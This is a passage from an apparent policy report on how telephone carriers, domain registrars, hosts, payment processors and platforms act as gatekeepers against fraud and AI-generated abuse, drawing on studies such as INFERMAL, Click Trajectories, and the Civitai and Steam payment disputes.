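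Neither set of proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In July the FCC still described both as proposals. The upstream rules would take effect no earlier than 12 months after official publication, so they could not apply before late 2027. In November the FCC did adopt rules on access to telephone numbers. Internet telephone companies will need new national security certifications before they can get American numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the vote on 19 November also barred several Chinese telecommunications firms from direct access.

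### Whether illegal calls and losses fell

Complaints about unwanted calls have fallen. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. The Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national Do Not Call list, received less than half as many complaints about unwanted calls in 2024 as in 2021.

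However, the losses that people reported to the Federal Trade Commission from frauds that began with a telephone call rose from about $700 million in 2021 to about $950 million in 2024. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Losses could rise while calls fell if fraudsters became better at choosing or persuading their victims. Complaints may also have fallen partly because people have stopped answering unknown numbers or no longer bother to report them.

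The fall in complaints is hard to credit to signing. During the same years, telephone companies expanded their blocking of suspicious calls, the FCC opened its database, and prosecutors pursued large robocall operations. Signing also covered too few calls to explain most of the fall, and it became less common in late 2024 and 2025. It may still have helped indirectly, because the programs that decide which calls to block use attestations as one input.

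The stronger argument for the system is that it helps show which telephone companies the illegal calls come from. In the calls that ZipDX analysed, 25 companies accounted for 80% of the illegal ones and 45 for 90%, which is few enough for a regulator to work through.

Telephone companies often know which other companies are sending scam calls. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, which tracebacks had repeatedly identified as a source of scam calls. The companies that took calls from SK Teleco learned this from the tracebacks and kept carrying them. Telephone companies earn money from the traffic they carry, so they have too little reason of their own to refuse it, which is Kraakman's second condition. The proposed fines of $2,500 per call are meant to give them a reason.

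## What do domain registration and hosting show?

The fraudster in the invented case also needs a web address that resembles the engineering company's, and a server to host the registration page. Sellers of web addresses were recording their customers' names long before telephone companies had to sign calls. Until 2018 anyone could look those names up, so researchers could check the records without the sellers' help, which they can't do with a telephone company's customer files.

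### How someone gets a web address

Web addresses, or domain names, pass through a chain of sellers. The customer, called the registrant, buys from a registrar such as GoDaddy, or from a reseller that buys wholesale from a registrar. The registrar enters the name in the database of the registry that manages its ending. Verisign runs .com, and DENIC runs Germany's .de. ICANN, a California non-profit, accredits registrars and sets contract terms for generic endings such as .com and .org. Country endings follow national law and their registry's own rules.

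A domain registrant has to give a name, postal address, email address and telephone number. For .com names, the registrar holds most of this data and the registry does not (Moynihan, 2024, *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2*). An investigator therefore has to find the registrar first, and then perhaps a reseller.

Registrars collect much more contact information than they verify. ICANN lets them wait until 15 days after the sale to confirm that a contact detail works. In *INFERMAL*, an ICANN-funded study of malicious registrations, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) tested what 31 registrars did before accepting payment. Twenty-six sent an email to confirm the address, but only six checked that the telephone number worked, and seven noticed a postcode two digits short. A fraudster could pass most of these checks with a new email account and an invented name.

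### The public register

WHOIS was the public directory of domain registrants. In 2010 ICANN published a draft of the *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC took 1,419 domain names from the five largest generic endings and checked whether post could reach the registrant's address, whether any independent record linked the registrant's name to that address, and whether the registrant, when telephoned, confirmed owning the domain and that the details were right.

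Only 23% of records passed all three tests, and 8% failed all of them. One record listed its address as Mucky Road, Mucksville. An earlier US government audit found missing or obviously false details in nearly 5% of records, but its staff read the entries without trying to contact anyone.

The 23% is easy to misuse, because many of the other records were probably true. NORC could not link a name to an address if the person had an unlisted telephone number, and some registrants would not take part in a survey. About 47% of records pass if the test is only whether NORC could reach the owner and confirm ownership. NORC found no stolen identities among the people it reached, and suggested that nobody needed to steal one because registrars would accept any name.

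Registrants could also hide legitimately. A privacy service publishes the registrant's name with the service's own contact details, while a proxy service registers the domain in its own name. In *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*, Clayton and Mansfield compared how often different kinds of website used these services, mostly in 2012 and 2013. They also had people telephone a sample of registrants, and estimated how often a call would fail to reach the registrant because the number was missing, hidden or dead, or belonged to someone who had never registered the domain.

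| Type of website | Used a privacy or proxy service | No way to reach the registrant by telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal pharmacies | 8.8% | 24.2% |
| Banks | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Legal adult sites | 44.2% | 55.1% |
| Misspellings of popular addresses | 48.2% | 67.7% |
| Names registered for phishing | 31.2% | 92.5% |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 54.8% | 91.8% |

Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or card details, used these services hardly more often than banks did, so a hidden name was poor evidence of crime. An unreachable registrant was better evidence, but checking this took a phone call, and almost half the banks would have been unreachable too. Clayton and Mansfield think banks kept their staff's numbers out of the directory so that customers would use the normal channels.

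False records still had some value. Clayton and Mansfield point out that people who invent many sets of details tend to leave patterns, which investigators can use to group domains. Some criminals also registered their first domain under their real name, before they learned to be careful.

### What an investigator can get now

When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, registrars were unsure how it applied to the WHOIS directory and, as Moynihan recounts, removed personal data from its public records worldwide. Since January 2025, registries and registrars for generic domains have had to offer a newer protocol, RDAP, in place of WHOIS, but its public records usually leave out private individuals' names too.

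DNS Research Federation's *Privacy/Proxy Services* found that 88% of the registration data for a large set of abusive domains was not directly available. Redaction is now the default for most people, so missing data doesn't mean that a registrant tried to hide, and it no longer distinguishes fraudsters from ordinary registrants.

Police, trademark owners and security researchers can ask the registrar for the hidden data. In November 2023 ICANN opened a central service for these requests, and registrars could choose whether to join. According to ICANN (2026), people submitted just over 3,700 requests in two years. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. The remaining 19% were partial approvals or requests for data already public. By the end of the two years, the participating registrars managed 46% of generic domains, so the service did not cover most of them.

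The denial rate probably exaggerates how often registrars refuse a proper request. *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)*, a page from OpenSRS, the wholesale business of the large registrar Tucows, explains that many requests came from registrants looking for help with their own domains. The service had no way to redirect them, so the registrar had to record them as denied. Domain Incite reported that Tucows left the pilot partly for this reason.

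If the fraudster used a proxy service, even a successful request produces only the proxy's name. ICANN treats complaints about this as outside its disclosure rules when the registrar has already published the proxy's details. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) lists 77 complaints about disclosure from September 2025 to March 2026. ICANN closed 47 as out of scope and investigated registrars in response to 26.

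The request service produced about a thousand full disclosures in two years, while Nosyk and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals deliberately registered 725,000 blocklisted domains in a single year. Most work against malicious domains evidently happens without anyone learning who registered them.

### What phishers look for in a registrar

Identity checks might still be worth having if they deter criminals. Nosyk and colleagues studied why phishers cluster at a few registrars. They collected web addresses from three lists of phishing sites between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked legitimate sites, they kept only domain names that were less than 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry then disabled. They had full data on the registrar's terms for 14,474 of these.

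They counted the phishing domain names for each combination of registrar and domain ending. The most common combination was .top names from NameSilo, with 1,807. They then used a regression to estimate how the count varied with each feature of the registrar's offer, holding the other features constant.

| Feature of the offer | Associated change in phishing names |
|---|---|
| Software access for opening accounts or registering names automatically | +401% |
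| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% |
| Email or telephone confirmed before purchase | −70% |
| Free security certificates | −81% |

The study's abstract describes the 49% as the effect of a dollar off the registration fee, but in the model it is the effect of advertised discounts.

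The result for free certificates is a reason to be careful with the whole table. Certificates let a website offer a secure connection, which phishers want, so if giving them away has any effect, it should attract phishers. Registrars that offer them free probably differ from the others in ways the model doesn't capture. The model also leaves out how many names each registrar sells. If big registrars are more likely to offer automated access, they would have more phishers among their customers even if phishers had no preference for it. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that these figures are correlations and don't establish a cause.

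Nosyk and colleagues' second model partly addresses this problem by comparing the phishing names with about 15,400 harmless ones, sampled to reflect registrars' market shares. Restrictions were associated with 19% lower odds that a name was malicious, and each dollar of discount with 1.3% higher odds. The regular price and the payment methods made no clear difference. These smaller effects better indicate what matters more to phishers than to other customers.

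Neither model isolates the effect of identity checks. "Restrictions" combines 14 features, including rules that limit a domain ending to one region or profession. The 70% figure is for confirming an email address or telephone number, which phishers can get for a few minutes' use. If that check works, it is probably by slowing down people who register names in bulk.

### Registries that ask who you are

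Denmark's domain registry, now called Punktum dk, began checking registrants' identities in November 2017, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Danes log in with the national electronic ID, and the registry looks them up in the population or company register. It assesses foreign registrants for risk and asks for documents from those who look doubtful.

DIFO, the organisation behind the registry, counted 3,075 probable scam shops under .dk that month, or 6.73% of all active web shops. At the end of March 2018 it counted 475, or 1.03%. Those figures work out to about 46,000 active shops on both dates, so the checks don't seem to have driven many honest shops away.

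The low level appears to have lasted. Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain* reports that of 3,578 names on Danish telecoms companies' court-ordered block lists, only seven ended in .dk, while 1,009 ended in .com. But almost all the blocked names involved intellectual property or gambling, so the list provides little evidence about phishing.

DIFO didn't measure where the scam shops went. Their owners could have reopened under .com within the hour. The owners would still have lost some sales if Danish shoppers trust .dk more, but the 85% fall in scam shops under .dk doesn't show that scam shops aimed at Danes fell by as much.

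For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan, about 12 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. On 14 December 2009, China's registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest reported price rose to about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, by Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, found that spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once. They used up their existing names over about six weeks and then switched to Russia's .ru, where registrations soon reached the old .cn level, and the total amount of spam did not change.

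The price and the paperwork requirements changed at the same time, so the Chinese case can't show which of them drove the spammers out. The benefit to .cn also didn't last. ICANN contrasts .dk, which reports little abuse, with .cn, which still requires identity verification but remains among the most abused domain endings. It concludes that much depends on how well a registry carries out its checks.

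The Dutch registry, SIDN, asks for identification only when it has a reason. According to SIDN's *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025*, it used identity checks to investigate about 4,500 reports and disabled 3,600 names because the registrants failed to identify themselves. Some may have been honest people who missed an email, but the 80% failure rate suggests that the reports were mostly right.

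There are more than six million .nl names, and SIDN's approach spares over 99.9% of registrants from showing a document. But the shop can take money until somebody reports it. SIDN does not say how many of the 3,600 reopened under another domain ending.

### The EU's common rule and its uneven start

A fraudster who can choose between domain endings will avoid those with strict registration rules. Article 28 of NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, is meant to reduce that choice. Registries, registrars and resellers must keep accurate and complete data on registrants and have procedures for verifying it. They must publish the data that isn't personal and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours.

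A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by October 2024. Moynihan counted only four countries that had written Article 28 into law by then. Germany's law came into force in December 2025, according to CircleID's *NIS2*, and Austria's was due to follow on 1 October 2026. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court for still having no complete law, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

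The directive doesn't specify what to check or how, so the countries that apply it have different requirements. IP Twins' *NIS2 for Domain Name Managers* (2026), a guide from a French registrar, gives examples. Portugal requires a working email address and telephone number before anyone can register a .pt name. Croatia's registry requires a signed and stamped declaration that the details are correct, but a foreign registrant can start using the name before the form arrives.

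Germany's domain registry, DENIC, automatically screens registrants' details and flags those that look false or incomplete. The registrar then has 24 days to resolve the problem. After that, DENIC emails the registrant and allows another five days before it disables the domain name. A scam shop that hopes to trade for a year may well lose its address this way, but a phisher can finish in an afternoon, long before the 29 days are up.

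The publication rule partly reverses the redaction of 2018. *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (webhosting.today, 2026) reported that the German company IONOS made all its business customers' registration data public in March 2026 and withdrew its privacy option. But a fraudster can still hide their details by registering as a private person.

*Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*, an opinion piece from the Dutch registry SIDN, warned early on that differing rules would send registrants to the cheapest and most convenient countries, and that abuse would follow them. In principle, the directive also covers foreign registrars that serve customers in the EU and requires them to appoint a representative there. It is unclear whether an American registrar selling .com names will check any harder when a customer gives an invented French address,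 because enforcement has barely begun.

### The companies that rent out servers

A web address only points to a server. The company that rents out the server, called the host, keeps its own customer records and can delete the page. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means of payment and the internet addresses the customer connected from, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to carry out similar checks.

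The proposal carried out an order President Trump signed in January 2021. According to the order, foreign hackers rent American servers briefly, often through resellers abroad, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain the records through legal process. A second part of the proposal, based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

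Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would rent from hosts in other countries. Limiting the checks to foreigners also saves less work than it seems to, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign until it has checked them. Anyone who wants to avoid the extra questions can claim to live in the United States.

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting. The 2021 order stayed in force, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Some hosts have begun checks anyway. Webhosting.today reports that Hetzner, a large German host, now uses an outside firm to verify new customers' identities.

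A fraudster turned away by Hetzner can go to a "bulletproof" host, which advertises that it ignores complaints. These companies sell what an identity rule is supposed to prevent, so they don't meet Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers will act reliably. But they need other companies to connect them to the internet. In November 2008, two network operators cut off McColo, a Californian host whose customers controlled much of the world's spam. Spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but returned to about its old level by the following spring.

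Sanctions have had a similar problem. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host. Four months later it sanctioned a British company that it accused of helping Aeza move its infrastructure to evade the sanctions.

### Takedowns and copies

Before April 2024, ICANN's contracts required registrars to deal with abuse complaints but set no clear duties or deadlines. Since then, registrars and registries for generic domain endings have had to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a name for phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site) or spam that delivers any of these. The fraudster's registration page would probably count as phishing, since it takes card details under the company's name. A site that only showed a faked video of a minister would not be covered,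 because the contracts leave most questions of content to hosts and courts.

No good comparison shows whether the new terms have reduced abuse. In *Submission of Interisle research report*, Rose and Aaron (2026) told ICANN that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of all generic names registered in 2025. So the problem is still large, but their letter gives no comparable figure for the years before the new terms.

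A registrar takes down a fraudulent site by suspending its domain name, so browsers can no longer find it. The page stays on the server, and the fraudster can point a new name at it. Nearly half the phishing names in *INFERMAL* cost $2 or less. If the host deletes the page instead, the fraudster can upload a copy to another host and keep the old name.

Suspensions did hurt one group of spammers. In September 2010 the registrar eNom agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that identifies illegal online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues followed 1,223 pharmacy names at eNom that spammers had advertised. By the end of January eNom had put 825 of them on hold, and another 151 had moved to other registrars. Of those 151, a hundred moved to a single registrar within three days. All hundred belonged to one pharmacy network, which had apparently anticipated the suspensions. But eNom had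 registered only 9% of the advertised pharmacy names in the sample, so the spammers had many others.

Liu and colleagues argued that a takedown has to come before spammers are done with a domain name, which for one spam network took less than six days. Registrars have since become very fast at taking names down. In *INFERMAL*, phishing names stayed up for about an hour on average after appearing on a blocklist, and it made little difference whether the researchers had also complained to the registrar. Yet phishers did not seem to avoid the faster registrars. Many victims enter their details within the first hour, and phishers already expect to lose the $2 they paid for the name.

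Suspended names can also return to the market. According to *Domain Takedown* (2020), more than 56% of the names that authorities and security companies had taken down over six years had since become available again.

Suspending the fraudster's look-alike address would stop that page from collecting the shareholders' fees, but it would not remove copies of the director's recording. A watermark or fingerprint could help to find those copies, which a registrar has no means of recognising. The registrar can find the fraudster's other addresses if the fraudster used the same card or email account to buy them, and it can suspend them all before the next recording goes out.

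## What do payment processors show?

A fraudster who loses a web address can buy another within minutes for a few dollars. The account that takes the shareholders' card payments is much harder to replace, because a bank has to agree to provide it and may end up refunding the victims.

### How a card payment reaches the seller

As McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*, a card payment involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the cardholder's bank, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, the merchant's bank and the merchant. When a shareholder pays the fraudster's registration fee, four things happen:

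1. The registration page sends the card number and the amount to the merchant's bank, often through a processor, a company that handles the technical work.
2. The merchant's bank uses the card network to ask the shareholder's bank for approval.
3. The shareholder's bank checks the request and reserves the money.
4. About a day later, the money moves to the merchant's bank, which credits the fraudster.

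Money-laundering laws require banks to identify their customers, but a merchant's bank also has a financial reason to do it. A cardholder can dispute a payment months later and get the money back, which is called a chargeback. If the merchant has disappeared by then, the merchant's bank pays. A telephone company loses little when a caller deceives someone, so it has less financial reason than a merchant's bank to refuse fraudsters. Chargebacks also give the shareholders a way to recover their fees, which a watermark can't do.

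Banks charge for this risk. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, while a seller in a risky trade, such as online medicines, might pay 10% or more. The bank also commonly holds back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, the bank has the equivalent of 18 days' sales, which the seller can lose if the bank closes the account.

### Following spam to the bank

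In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which of the services spammers depend on would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the sites, picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods or software, and matched them to 45 sales programmes. A programme supplied the shop's design, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

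The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 got far enough to produce a payment record. The card issuer shared those records, which identified the merchant's bank for each purchase. Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods.

That is a share of spam, not of sales, and it leaves out pornography and gambling, which the study did not cover. It also assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank, although nearly all the purchases fitted that pattern. Even allowing for this, the banks stood out from the other services:

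| Service | Share of the busiest company | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% | Minutes, often for under $1 a name |
| Web hosting | Over 10% | Little delay, from about $30 a month |
| Card payments | Over 60% | Days or weeks, plus setup fees and any money the old bank keeps |

An investigator can identify a seller's bank by making a test purchase, and the bank's records should then identify the seller. But those records may name only a shell company. Levchenko and colleagues found one payment provider that advertised ready-made companies for immediate use. Records from music distributors and registrars can have the same problem. The bank's power to close the account therefore matters more than what it knows about the customer.

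### What happened when banks closed the accounts

When the 2011 study came out, hardly anyone was trying to close these accounts systematically. Brand owners soon began buying counterfeits of their own products, finding out which banks had taken the payments and complaining to the card networks. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the network then warned the merchant's bank, which could investigate and contest the complaint. A bank that neither contested it nor stopped the sales faced escalating fines.

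The most determined campaign, against sellers of counterfeit software, began in November 2011. McCoy and colleagues describe the complainant only as a major software manufacturer, but their co-author Savage (2013) identifies it as Microsoft in slides.

McCoy and colleagues kept buying from 40 programmes over two years, completing 429 orders, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Accounts also closed for other reasons, so the researchers could compare what happened next in both groups:

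| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld funds. But the table gives little evidence that complaints generally put sellers out of business, because 18% and 21% are almost the same. For medicines, the share of accounts with no further successful purchase was lower after complaints, at 4 of 32 compared with 26 of 141.

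The results were different for software, where purchases stopped succeeding after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 closures without a complaint. The numbers are small, and some sellers may have been refusing the researchers while still serving real customers. One of the software sellers' main banks also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons. The sellers' own messages are more convincing. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and asked them to send no more customers, and a forum member soon reported that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

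McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because the company targeted every programme and then every new account, so that no bank would want such a customer. Occasional complaints only made business more expensive.

### How the sellers adapted

Two software programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and selling counterfeits of other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand. Some pharmacies tried the same approach by replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent, though customers might not recognise the name.

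Others tried to screen out investigators. Pharmacies phoned new customers to confirm orders, blocked cards from particular banks and asked for scans of driving licences. These illegal shops were in effect running their own know-your-customer checks, which their customers hated. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now being completed.

Sellers also lied to the banks. Each merchant account has a category code for the type of business. In the study, almost 90% of pharmacy payments had the right code in 2010, but the figure fell to about 30% in the last two months, after Visa tightened its rules for pharmacies. Many pill sales now carried codes for cosmetics or groceries. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

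There is less evidence from later years, and no comparable measurement from the 2020s seems to be public. McCoy (2016) described payment companies that worked for counterfeiters and shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. LegitScript's *Transaction Laundering* (2023), a guide from a company that sells merchant monitoring, warns that fast online sign-up lets people open merchant accounts with less information, which makes it easier to hide one business behind another.

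Mastercard has since given merchants' banks new duties aimed at scams like the fraudster's. According to *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, by the payments company Cartis Payments, these banks must scan a new merchant's website before processing any payments. They must then investigate warning signs, such as a run of refunds, within 72 hours and cut off any merchant they confirm as a scam. The fraudster could still collect money for a few days, and the recording gives shareholders only until Friday. But if the bank holds back part of the money, a quick fraud may not earn much.

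### From illegal goods to rules about content

Card networks have long banned illegal sales, but their rules on adult content also govern how a website handles uploads. *Mastercard now requires merchants to show 'documented consent' for adult content* (Patriquin, 2021) traces these rules to December 2020, when Mastercard stopped serving Pornhub after finding unlawful content there in a review prompted by a *New York Times* column. Within days, Pornhub removed millions of videos uploaded by unverified users.

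In April 2021 Mastercard extended its demands to every site selling adult content. Verdeschi (2021), a Mastercard executive, listed them in *Protecting our network, protecting you*. A site must verify and document the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in content, and review content before publishing it. It must deal with complaints about illegal or non-consensual material within seven working days, and let anyone shown in a video ask for its removal. The site's bank must certify that the site has effective controls.

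The rules took effect that October, and Visa later adopted very similar ones, according to a notice reposted by Melon Farmers (2023). They amount to a know-your-customer rule for uploaders that took effect in many countries at once without a vote in any legislature. They also cover the people shown, whom a check on the uploader alone would miss. For an AI-generated fake of a real woman, her documented consent is more relevant than the uploader's name.

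Some sites shut down instead. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), which the civil liberties group and several sex workers' organisations sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, cites AVN Stars. The site stopped paying performers for their content at the start of 2022 and announced that it would close that April. The commission does not appear to have acted on the complaint.

### Civitai and the models of real people

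Civitai is a website where people share AI image models, including small add-on files that let a general model draw a particular person. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 15% were designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. Visitors could also generate images there with a currency called Buzz, which they mostly bought by card.

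According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai tried to compromise by banning several fetishes and depictions of self-harm, and by ending earnings from content showing real people. Its processor still left, a day earlier than Civitai had warned customers in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

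On 22 May, the day card payments stopped, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Even fan art of Indiana Jones was banned if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai described the ban as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws, including a US law on intimate images signed that week, so payment pressure was probably not the only cause.

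The ban removed at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had begun copying the models before the ban, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, a large general site for AI models, under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people find the copies by searching for the original names. About a tenth of the models were therefore easy to find again within two months, not counting any private copies.

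*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, examined sexual image models that users shared through one such archive. Sites had deleted 63% of these models at least once, but all the deleted ones were still available to download. People built the archive to preserve models that other sites had removed, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how many deleted models survive.

It is also unclear whether the ban pushed people towards 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts there and found that mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which it describes as a possible result of Civitai's ban. But its data starts on 9 June, after the ban, so it can't compare the rise with normal levels before the ban.

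404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted sexual content and models of celebrities that July because of the same pressure. In October, Civitai regained card payments, but only for a separate site that has no sexual content and uses the processor Stripe. The main site kept its sexual content and did not take cards. The processors had originally objected to all sexual content, but most of it stayed on Civitai, while even innocent pictures of real people disappeared.

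### The games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving game shops that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Within days Steam, the largest shop for PC games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many games, notably ones with incest themes. The smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many unrelated to the complaint.

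In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (1 August 2025), Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, told reporters that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their banks, not to Valve. The processors had then rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage its brand.

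Both accounts can be true. A card network can publish a broad rule, a bank can interpret it cautiously, and a processor can pass on a stricter demand. A game developer then has no obvious company to appeal to. Itch.io soon restored free adult games to its search results because no processor handles payments for them, while paid ones had to wait for further review.

### Paid nudification services

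Nudification services turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. *It Takes a Forum* identified 54 commercial ones that people promoted on Reddit, some with referral links. This promotion resembles the old spam programmes, so an investigator could probably fight it the same way, by making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. An EU ban on such apps, in force since December 2026, should make some of those complaints easier to support.

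*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudification websites by the publication Indicator, which estimated that the business was worth more than $36 million. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general wrote to payment companies asking them to refuse sellers of fake nudes. Apple has removed some nudification apps from its store after press reports. But no published study appears to have measured whether action by payment companies or app stores has reduced the number of fake nudes or the services' revenue.

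The clearest closure is that of Mr.DeepFakes, a site for fake pornography with more than 650,000 users. It shut down in May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" withdrew permanently, and said it had also lost too much data to continue. Nobody has publicly identified the provider or shown that payments were involved.

Payment companies have not always been eager to act. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe turned away adult performers while processing payments for sites, including Civitai, that people used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

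### Private power over lawful speech

The ACLU and its allies make the fullest case against this kind of control, arguing that Mastercard has gained a power over speech that Congress does not have. The US Constitution protects lawful pornography from government censorship, but it doesn't bind card companies. Mastercard handles close to a quarter of American card payments, and American Express does not serve adult sites, so a site that loses Mastercard has few alternatives.

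The ACLU also objects that the rules are vague. They ban content that merely purports to be illegal, without defining what that means, so cautious sites remove scenes in which consenting adults act out something that would be a crime if it were real. In a survey of 105 online performers that the ACLU cites, 90% reported at least one harm from the policy, such as a closed account, deleted work or interrupted pay. The survey is too small to show how common these harms are across the industry, but it gives a good idea of what they are.

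Supporters answer that payment companies can act where victims have no other remedy. NCOSE (2021), an American group that campaigns against pornography, praised Mastercard for listening to survivors and refusing to profit from abuse. Levchenko and colleagues argue on practical rather than moral grounds. The spammers' banks were in countries such as Azerbaijan and Latvia, where selling the goods might not have been illegal, so an American court could do little. But the buyers mostly had Western cards. If American banks refused to settle certain types of payment with the few foreign banks involved, the trade would lose most of its income. The United States had already restricted payments for online gambling in a similar way.

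How persuasive this is depends on what a complainant has to prove. In the software campaign, the complainant had bought a specific counterfeit, and the merchant's bank could dispute the claim. Civitai's processors rejected a whole category of content, most of it legal, and nobody had to show that any particular image broke the law. To keep the benefits of the first approach, a payment company could require evidence about specific items, publish its reasons and let those affected appeal. This would cost more than dropping the customer, which is probably why processors so often do that instead.

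### Content that earns nothing, and payment without a bank

Payment rules affect commercial fraudsters most, just as a music service can hurt streaming fraudsters by withholding royalties. The rules have almost no effect on individual harassers or state-backed propagandists, who don't need anyone to pay for what they make.

4chan is an example of a community without payments. *It Takes a Forum* found only nine Bitcoin links in all the posts it analysed, and three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to make images independently. Members shared models and guides free of charge. Payment pressure can still affect such a community indirectly, as when Civitai deleted models that 4chan members used, but it can't remove copies they have already saved.

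Cryptocurrency weakens the method even where money is involved. A seller can receive it without a merchant's bank, so no bank has to check the seller, hold back part of the revenue or refund a victim. Identity checks happen instead at the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but a seller can choose a lax exchange or spend the coins directly.

Customers are less willing than sellers to switch payment methods. When counterfeit software sellers turned to PayPal and Bitcoin in 2012, it didn't save their businesses. Cryptocurrency is much more familiar now, but Civitai's experience suggests that losing card payments still drives customers away. It offered cryptocurrency and gift cards instead, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September.

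Some of that drop probably had other causes. Civitai had urged customers to stock up on Buzz and buy annual memberships before the cutoff, so some had no need to buy again by September. Others may have left because of the new content bans. But these were regular users who already wanted the product, whereas shareholders expecting compensation from an engineering company might well become suspicious if the registration page asked for a fee in Bitcoin.

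## Do platforms read and keep the marks, and does the law make them?

A payment company can drop a seller without examining any files. A watermark, however, helps only if somebody runs a detector, and signed metadata helps only if somebody reads it and passes it on. In the invented case, the video site is the obvious place to do this because it has both the file and the customer's account when the fraudster uploads the director's recording. It could read the voice tool's mark, warn viewers and note who posted the recording. Journalists have tested whether large platforms read the marks and warn viewers.

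### Posting marked content to see what happens

Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, which suggests that removal was routine, although the test used only one video. Only YouTube labeled the video, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers see only if they click through to it. OpenAI had also hidden a watermark in the video, but at the time only its staff could run the detector.

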